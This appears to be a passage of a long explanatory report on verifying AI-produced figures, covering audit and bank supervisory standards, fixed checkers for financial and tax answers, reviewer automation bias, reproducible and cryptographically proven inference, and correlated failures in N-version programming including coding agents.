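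That 84% doesn't measure how many figures the model read correctly, because one misread item makes the sum of a whole group wrong, while two errors can cancel out. In each volume, totals that appear in two tables matched in 93% to 98% of cases, but sums of items matched their printed totals in only 74% to 85%. One of the researchers works at Google, which makes the model, so the figure comes partly from the vendor.

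### Controls that are older than computers

Businesses have long used similar checks on their own staff. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction in two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in the other, and total debits must equal total credits. The books don't balance if the clerk enters $7,800 of interest on one side and $8,700 on the other, but they do if the clerk enters an incorrect $6,600 on both sides, so that error stays hidden, as the misread rate did.

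Reconciliation against an outside record can catch that error. At the end of the first year, the company's books show a payment of $36,600 to the lender, but the bank statement shows that $37,800 left the account. The comparison works because the bank's record does not come from the company's books.

Many companies also require a second person to approve a payment. That person can notice the 6.5% if they open the contract, but if they see only a summary of the schedule, they have the same wrong rate as everyone else.

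### Recalculation and outside evidence in an audit

An auditor has to test figures produced by people who may have reasons to distort them. The PCAOB, which sets audit standards for US listed companies, distinguishes several ways of doing this in its standard on evidence. Recalculation means checking the mathematical accuracy of information, as the code did with the loan schedule. Reperformance means independently repeating a procedure or control that the company's staff carried out, such as redoing the December bank reconciliation from the original statement. In analytical procedures, the auditor estimates what a figure should be and investigates significant differences. An auditor who knows that similar loans cost about 6.5% would expect about $7,800 of interest in the first year, and would ask why the accounts show 15% less.

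Some figures, such as the amount of customer debt a company will never collect, have no exact right value to recalculate. A separate PCAOB standard, AS 2501, allows auditors to test how the company made its estimate, look at what happened afterwards, or develop an independent expectation to compare with the estimate. Suppose the company expects to lose $40,000. The auditor applies industry loss rates to the overdue invoices and gets a range of $55,000 to $70,000, so the company has to explain the gap. If the auditor had used the company's own loss rates, the result would mostly have repeated the company's assumption.

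PCAOB standards treat evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. One mistake or one dishonest manager can affect all of a company's records. A lender keeps separate books and would lose money by understating the interest it is owed, so its confirmation of the interest rate is unlikely to contain the same error. Auditors also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, so ten recalculations from a misread interest rate provide no more assurance than one.

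Outside evidence loses some of this value if it reaches the auditor through the company. When a company supplies electronic information from someone else, the auditor should find out where it came from and how the company processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. The PCAOB also treats original documents as more reliable than converted ones, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. By that reasoning, a bank statement that an AI system has converted to a spreadsheet is weaker evidence than the original statement.

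Software lets auditors recalculate far more than a sample. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes auditors using software to recalculate company data, or to compare it with their own expectations or third-party data, sometimes for every transaction in an account. The notice concerns amendments that update the standards for this kind of analysis but do not specifically address AI. They apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

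### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks also depend on figures that no fixed formula can confirm, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Supervisors call the methods that produce such estimates models, and from 2011 their guidance on how to test them was SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

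Under SR 26-2, a bank validates a model by checking whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, comparing its outputs with what happened, and continuing to monitor it in use. The comparison with outcomes is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, but a bank may have to wait five years to find out whether a five-year forecast was right. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough knowledge and independence to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. They warn that shared data, assumptions or methods can make several models go wrong at the same time.

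The agencies describe all this as sound practice and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. If a bank uses a language model to read loan contracts and a spreadsheet to recompute the interest, the guidance covers neither. It does cover a statistical model that later uses the interest figure to estimate losses.

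For everything outside the guidance, the agencies leave the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management. A bank that uses AI to read contracts therefore has to decide for itself:

- which outputs need a second calculation, and where that calculation gets its inputs
- how large a mismatch to tolerate, and who investigates the rest
- how much testing to do before first use, and who is independent enough to challenge the results
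- who answers for an error that gets through

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will still ask about testing and effective challenge, and that banks should be able to name one accountable person for every AI agent. It also points out that agents often work in chains, each using the previous one's output as input. If one agent misreads a rate, the error could spread through several steps, each of which passes its own arithmetic check.

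Supervisors have since started to address this gap without imposing rules. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination but have not required specific practices. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

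In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. It suggests stricter controls where a failure could have more serious consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may have a person either approve each action beforehand or monitor the system with the power to step in. The bank can choose between these because the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

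### How well fixed checks have worked on AI output

The best recent evidence comes from *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), which presents a checker that takes its figures from the machine-readable tags in US listed companies' accounts instead of reusing the AI system's reading. The tags, in a format called XBRL, identify each figure along with its period and unit. To check a model's figure for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, the checker adds the tagged amounts for research ($34,550 million) and for selling and administration ($27,601 million) and compares the total, $62,151 million, with the model's figure. It allows a difference of half a unit in the last digit reported, here $0.5 million. A language model helps to plan the calculation, but the formula must come from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. If the checker cannot establish the formula or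 a figure, it gives no verdict.

Hall and colleagues tested the fixed checker on answers from six language models to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong. In one of these tests, a language model acting as judge accepted 87 wrong answers from the open model Qwen3-30B. The judge also accepted only 166 right answers, while the fixed checker accepted 304.

The result is less impressive because two of the test sets favored the checker. Hall and colleagues built the largest set, of 600 questions, from the same calculation rules in company filings that the checker uses, so the checker and the reference answers share a source. For the second set, they added 19 definitions to the checker's list of 59 specifically for those questions. The third set, TAT-DQA, is a harder test, and the checker gave no verdict on 20% to 38% of the answers in it, depending on the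 model.

Reading the filing separately also causes false alarms. With GPT-5.5 on the 600 questions, the checker rejected at most 40 answers, and 37 of the rejected answers were correct. In one such case, the checker compared a correct 2025 figure with data for 2026. But a false alarm at least prompts someone to look, unlike a shared misreading.

Fixed code has also done well on tax returns, which are difficult because there are so many rules. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code, with a separate function for each computed box. They ran the code on example returns and had the model rewrite any function whose box came out wrong. They then used new returns by professional accountants, taken from *TaxCalcBench* (2025). GPT-6 with web search got 66% of these completely right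 when it worked them out directly, while the code GPT-6 had written got them all right. The best model in *TaxCalcBench* got about 32% right in July 2025.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages for models working directly are consistent with 50 returns and those for the code with 40, so the two approaches may not have been tested on the same returns. The quality of the code also varied greatly with the model that wrote it. Code from Claude Opus 5.5 got 85% of returns right after the box-by-box repair, and 95% after a simpler form of debugging. Each test case also supplied the taxpayer's figures, so the test did not involve reading them from a payslip.

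These results are mostly independent. Hall and colleagues are university researchers, as are most of Han's team, though one member works at the company Pramaana Labs. But both experiments used prepared questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence of how often such checks fail in a working bank or accounts department. Error rates also don't show what the errors cost. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) addresses this by using real tax penalties to estimate the cost of deploying a system that combines a language model with a solver.

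### Tolerances and missing rules

A tolerance that is harmless for one invoice can be expensive over a year. Suppose a company automatically pays any invoice within $1 of the recomputed total, and a supplier's software makes every invoice 80 cents too high. Each one passes, and after 50,000 invoices the company has overpaid by $40,000.

Adding up the signed differences would expose this. Correct rounding to the nearest cent is off by up to half a cent in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 cents. Over 50,000 independent invoices, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.29 × √50,000 cents, or about 65 cents. A total difference of more than a few dollars would therefore need another explanation.

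Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, measured how tolerances affect the detection of errors in company accounts. Panda inserted 1,942 single errors of known size into the accounts of 43 large US companies, then ran a program that checks 15 rules, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. The program caught 52.8% of the errors with a tolerance of 0.01%, 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%. It raised no false alarms at any tolerance, but only because Panda had made sure the original accounts satisfied all 15 rules exactly. Real accounts contain rounding and gaps, so a checker used on them can't be quite so strict.

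Even with the strictest tolerance, the program missed almost half the errors, because none of its rules used the altered figures. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a profit figure that differed between them, but only 14% of errors in comparisons between years. At that tolerance, the size of an error hardly affected whether the program caught it.

With rules added to cover 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. One of the new rules treated spending on equipment as a company's entire cash flow from investing, because the data left out items such as acquisitions.

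Many business decisions also depend on facts that arithmetic can't check. An invoice can be consistent and still charge for goods that never arrived. Recomputing a borrower's debt-to-income ratio doesn't show whether the borrower is about to lose their job. *LAVA* recalculates only the numerical rules and leaves all others to a language model's judgment, so one line of a report may be marked "passed" because of a calculation and another because of the model's judgment.

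### Reviewers who approve without checking

When the code finds a mismatch, the outcome depends on the person who receives it. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote more than 2,500 words of documentation for an old program. The customer's experts said it looked good after reading the first 10 to 20 lines, a small part of the document. This is a vendor's anecdote, without error rates.

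If a checker has miss rate *m*, and the reviewer approves a share *w* of its alerts without looking, the miss rate of the whole arrangement is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *w*

provided that the reviewer is no more careful with the wrong answers than with the right ones, and judges correctly when they do look. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the checker let 5 errors through and flagged 95. If the reviewer waves through half the alerts, another 47 or 48 get through, and the escape rate rises from 0.5% to about 5%. A perfect checker would barely improve on that, since half of all errors would still escape.

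False alarms encourage reviewers to approve rejected answers without reading them. In the test of GPT-5.5's financial answers, a reviewer who did this every time would have been right more than nine times out of ten. A manager who checked only how often the reviewer was right would not notice the problem. Adding a few known errors to the alerts gives a direct estimate of *w*.

The form of the question put to the reviewer matters too. The Microsoft article recommends asking experts to confirm or correct each rule that the AI extracted, instead of asking whether the whole document is correct. For the loan schedule, the software could show the reviewer the relevant page of the contract and ask them to type in the interest rate without seeing the AI system's figure. This is harder to do without reading the page, and it gives the code a rate that did not come from the AI system.

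## Running the same model again to confirm what was computed

Fixed code can recalculate the interest on a loan, but it cannot repeat the step in which a language model read the rate from the contract. Repeating that step means running the same model on the same contract again. A matching rerun can establish that a named model, with given weights (the numbers set by training), input and settings, produced a given output, but not that the model read the rate correctly.

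### Who needs to know which model ran

Customers of a hosted model see only the text the provider sends back. The provider could be running a smaller model than it advertises, or a quantized one, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. By a rough measure of how the model called external tools, some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. Honest providers need checks too, because they can make mistakes. A bug in Anthropic's service prevented the software from choosing the most likely words, and nobody detected it for weeks, even though the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

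Auditors may need to reproduce a model's exact response long after it was given, particularly in finance, health care and law. An auditor who has certified a model may also want evidence that the provider is serving that model to customers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this use model transparency. If rival countries agreed to restrain AI development, inspectors could check a data centre's reports by rerunning a sample of the reported work.

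### Why a plain rerun often fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt should always produce the same text. But in an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times this way and got 80 different outputs.

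The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with only a few significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The bracket in the second line should equal −65,503. But at that size the format can store only multiples of 32, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

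Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the results. The split depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified this as the main reason hosted models' outputs vary, because the batch size changes with the load on the server. The software version and the chip also matter. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA chips, the A100 gave the right answer, 0.0020, and the L40S gave 0.

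Such small differences matter when two tokens have almost the same score. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the two best scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions, and that moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by about 0.06. A changed token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the text can change too. If rounding changed one token in 500, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have an 86% chance of containing at least one change. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems. Depending on the model and the set, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types.

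A rerun can also fail to reproduce the output because the input has changed without anyone noticing. The standard prompt template for the Llama 3.2 model inserts the current date, so a rerun the next day starts from a different prompt. In tests that ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the outputs differed because of this.

### Making two runs agree

Many services choose tokens partly at random. One common method adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the noise from a number called the seed, so two runs with the same seed add the same noise, but their rounding can still differ.

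Engineers can deal with the rounding by making the software add numbers in a fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this whatever the batch size. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. The new mode made the model about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that avoids slowing everything down. It generates tokens in the usual fast way, replays them with a fixed order of addition before releasing them, and goes back if the results differ.

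These methods alone don't make different chips produce the same results. Cooper and colleagues made every chip use the same order of operations in the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work. All three chips then produced identical text in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because of a part of the model they had not changed.

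Exact agreement also helps a user who cannot run the model. The user can hire two providers and, if their outputs differ, have a referee find the first step where they disagree. The referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that must contain the first difference, and so on. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and the referee recomputes only the disputed step. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol of this kind, which works as long as one of the two providers is honest. Two honest providers with different chips could still get different results because of rounding, so *Verde* (2025) includes a library of operations that give the same result on different hardware.

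### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check for cases where exact agreement is impossible. The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the computer can process all the tokens in parallel. The checker uses the provider's seed to work out which token the trusted copy would have chosen at each position and how much lower the provider's token scores. It averages these gaps and rejects the answer if the average exceeds a threshold, which it sets by measuring honest runs.

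With the same seed, honest runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens. The check could distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler change, rounding the model's stored record of the earlier text to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect because a slightly altered model often chooses the same token as the original at more than 95% of positions.

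The more kinds of hardware the checker has to allow for, the higher the threshold must be and the more small faults the check misses. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed several hardware set-ups for one of their three models, the basic version of the check could not reliably detect that the provider had set the randomness slightly too high, though it could when both sides used the same set-up. Any tolerance also leaves a dishonest provider some room to depart from the stated computation unnoticed.

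### Exact replay and emulation

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that a checker usually doesn't need a tolerance. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results down to the last bit, without any special settings. The only exceptions came from certain routines for weights stored as integers, which add up partial sums in whatever order they happen to finish. For everything else, a provider can make exact replay possible by recording:

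- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the form in which the provider uses them
- how the work was divided among several chips
- the software versions, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each step, which is one whole number

The checker can then rerun the computation on the same type of chip, or emulate that chip on an ordinary processor by reproducing every rounding step. Badash and colleagues worked out the steps for matrix multiplication by feeding chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips. Their emulator reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly. Cankaya built an emulator for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and compared its main components with real runs on four NVIDIA chips. In most tests every intermediate value matched. On the H100, with an input of only 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step differed because NVIDIA's software had switched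 to a proprietary routine. Cankaya's emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type.

Emulation is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the checker tests *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

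If 0.1% of records are false and 3,200 sequences are tested, the chance of testing at least one false record is 96%. Cankaya estimates that testing 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take the raw computing power of about three server processors for a large model. Testing ten times as many sequences, each much longer, would take about 275. Emulation probably multiplies both figures by at least ten, making the range roughly 30 to 2,750 processors.

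The 96% figure holds only if false records are scattered independently. But the 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64, and a faulty server could spoil whole batches. If one batch in 1,000 were entirely wrong, testing 50 batches would find a bad one only about 5% of the time. Sampling also does little for someone who cares about one particular answer. The smaller sample would cover about 0.001% of the daily traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

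### Checking part of an answer

A checker can also save work by repeating only part of an answer. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, rely on the fact that each token depends only on the text before it. The checker gives the model the prompt and the first part of the answer, lets it continue, and compares the continuation with the original. On one GPU, writing a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, while repeating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth of the time.

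Checking one passage cannot reveal changes in the others, so Chong and colleagues have several checkers choose passages at random. In their simulation, someone has altered 2 of an answer's 20 segments. Five checkers who test one segment each find an alteration about 40% of the time, and ten checkers do so 65% of the time. If the ten test two segments each, the detection rate rises to 88%, but together they generate 20 segments, as many as in the whole answer. One checker who regenerated all 20 would be certain to find the alterations, so at that point the scheme divides the work among checkers without reducing the total.

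The method also needs identical hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one GPU model and checked it on another, honest answers failed.

### Cryptographic proofs

Sometimes the user cannot rerun the model, perhaps because they have no suitable computer or the provider keeps the weights secret. The provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof that the output came from a particular model. Such proofs rely on random challenges, as Freivalds' test does. In one widely used technique, a prover claims that a billion numbers add up to a certain total, then answers about 30 short rounds of challenges. A false claim almost certainly fails one of them. These proofs are sound in the sense used earlier, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

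Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. In 2024, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took almost 15 minutes.

The overhead has since fallen a great deal. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds without the weights. It applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version's first choice of token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof therefore covers the model customers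 use only if the provider serves them the whole-number version. Solberg's proofs can also leak information about the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof covers only one token.

Because proving adds so much overhead, a provider may prove only a sample of its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that proving took about 103 times as long as running a small model, so it proposes proving at most 1% of responses. To reduce the work, Anchuri and colleagues instead have the provider commit to all the model's internal values and the checker recompute only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. The provider's part takes milliseconds. The check can show that the provider used a substantially different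 model, but it cannot guarantee that every step was right.

### A perfect match with a wrong answer

If the model misreads the 6.5% loan rate as 5.5%, an exact rerun returns 5.5% again, and a cryptographic proof would certify that the model returned 5.5%. An exact rerun misses all of the model's own errors and raises no false alarms, so a match doesn't change the odds that the answer is wrong. Chong and colleagues state that their method cannot eliminate hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes make.

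A mismatch doesn't show that the answer is wrong either. In the one problem on which Cooper and colleagues' chips still disagreed, the wording differed but all three reached the same final answer. (Running a model many times with different seeds and taking a vote can correct occasional slips, but that is a different check, because it relies on the variation that a replay removes.)

Faithful execution does matter indirectly. If a bank finds in testing that a model misreads 3% of contracts, that figure applies only to answers from the same model with the same settings, and a rerun can confirm that both are unchanged. A rerun can also catch wrong answers caused by a fault in the service, like Anthropic's bug, as long as the trusted copy does not run the same faulty software.

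## Separately written programs, and the arithmetic of shared errors

A rerun of the same model repeats the model's mistakes, but a program that somebody else wrote for the same task may not. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the programs on every input and uses the answer that most of them give. Engineers already used voting in hardware, where if one of three identical parts breaks, the other two can outvote it. Identical copies don't help with software, because they all contain the same bugs.

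The idea is older than electronic computers. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, says Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, by which he meant people, for a calculation.

The method was long rare because of its cost. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that three programs cost roughly three times as much as one, so interest came mostly from people working on safety-critical systems. Airbus used separately written programs in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. AI systems now write programs so cheaply that one developer can have dozens of versions. Whether that helps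 depends on how often the versions fail on the same inputs.

### A vote of three, if failures are independent

Suppose three programs each fail on a share *p* of inputs, and that whether one fails has no bearing on the others. The vote fails if exactly two programs fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. The sum is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each program fails on 1% of inputs, the vote fails on about 0.03%. The vote counts as failed whenever two programs are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ and no answer has a majority.

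Very reliable software is hard to test, so multiplying failure rates like this would save a lot of testing if the programs failed independently. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of flight-control software to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. By the method that Littlewood and colleagues describe, showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or half a million years. About 4,600 tests without a failure are enough to show that a program fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together at most once in a million uses, which would take 4.6 million tests to show directly. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such extreme levels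 of reliability either.

### Why programs fail together even when the teams never talk

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart isn't enough. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, which later writers call the difficulty of *x*. Now pick two of the programs at random, with no influence of one choice on the other. On a particular input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that turn up in use, and writing E for the average, gives

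probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step is the definition of the variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is what independence predicts. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely. When it is positive, programs from the same population fail together more often than independence predicts. This happens even without copying, because when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

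If the two programs come from different sources, the inputs may have difficulty *a*(*x*) for one and *b*(*x*) for the other. The formula then becomes

probability that both fail = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both sources and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose programs each fail on 1% of inputs. In the first case, all inputs are equally difficult. In the second, all the failures occur on a hard 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time.

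| | All inputs equally difficult | All failures on a hard 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1% | 1% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Exactly one of two programs fails | 1.98% | 1% |
| A vote of three fails | 0.03% | 1% |

In the second case, both programs fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, and a quarter of 2% is 0.5%, fifty times the rate that independence predicts. With *p* = ½, the formula 3*p*² − 2*p*³ gives ½, so the vote among three programs fails on half of the hard inputs. That is 1% of all inputs, the same failure rate as a single program.

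Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one of them, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, 10% of programs fail on each of the hardest inputs, and an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote of five programs then fails about a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, but five would be enough if failures were independent.

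Extra programs can make errors more likely. If 60% of programs fail on a particular input, one program picked at random fails on it 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a very large vote fails almost always.

### Measuring how far failures coincide

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. Here *a*(*x*) is the chance that the first makes a certain kind of error on task *x*, and *b*(*x*) is the chance that the second misses it. The coincident-failure ratio is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected under independence. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the two systems tend to fail on the same tasks.

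The ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the writer's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted without the writer's help. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 10% were wrong and a miss rate of 5% gave an escape rate of 0.5%. If that 5% came from planted errors and the checker misses 20% of the writer's own, the true escape rate is 2% and the ratio is 4. Planted errors can therefore make a checker look much safer than it is.

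Ratios from different experiments are hard to compare because the maximum possible ratio depends on how often the programs fail. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs, they fail together on at most 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. If each fails on 1 input in 10,000, the ratio can reach 10,000.

### Methods that fail on different inputs

A negative covariance would make joint failures rarer than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams required to use different methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. They found that using different methods makes joint failure less likely, and in theory even less likely than independence predicts. Suppose programs written by one method fail half the time on one 2% of inputs,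 and programs written by another method fail half the time on a completely different 2%. Each program still fails on 1% of inputs, but two programs written by different methods never fail together. For votes of three, Littlewood and Miller found no simple, practical rule for choosing the best mix of methods.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) present recent evidence that this can happen. They collected thousands of programs that people had submitted for three problems on a programming contest website before language models were common, and had 14 models write more for the same problems. They then examined pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed. This rule suits a reactor protection system, where either program can order a shutdown, better than it suits a program that has to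 give one right answer.

On a problem about the divisibility of factorials, Almeida and colleagues kept only the better programs, so that an average program failed about once in 100,000 tests. Compared with a single program, a pair of human-written programs failed 212 times less often, a pair of model-written programs 119 times less often, and a mixed pair 407 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed 100,000 times less often, so even the mixed pairs fell far short. On another problem, some mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, with one result showing a 2.9-million-fold improvement, again when an average program failed about once in 100,000 tests. Almeida and colleagues call this an anomaly and warn that estimates become unreliable when so few faulty programs are left in the sample.

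Still, the mixed pairs may have done well on that second problem because many of the human-written programs shared a mistake that programs from commercial models mostly avoided. Each program receives two numbers, *i* and *j*, and must find the length of the longest sequence that any starting number between them produces when even numbers are halved and odd numbers are tripled and increased by 1. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, the human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. The tests used every *i* from 1 to 100 with every *j* from 1 to 50, and exactly 3,725 of those pairs have *i* larger than *j*. Many programmers therefore probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from smaller, freely downloadable models also did poorly on 3,725 tests, so replacing a person with a model doesn't by itself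 remove a shared assumption.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran the classic experiment on independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two US universities to write the same program in Pascal. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, test 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could look things up but not discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

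Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the experiment's comparison routine ignored very small differences, so the results could differ in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero at one of them, and forgot that the angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle. Shared faults occurred at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's program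 had several of them.

Two programs can share a fault and still fail at different rates. The missing 180-degree case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, but the first program failed whenever the second did.

Littlewood and colleagues report that voting among three programs was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as using a single program. The average program failed 702 times in the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed about once. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

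Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result because they had studied only one problem, with programs of just 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

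### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 models between them, and asked each model for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. Ron and colleagues ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

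| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about a tenth of the single average | 131 |

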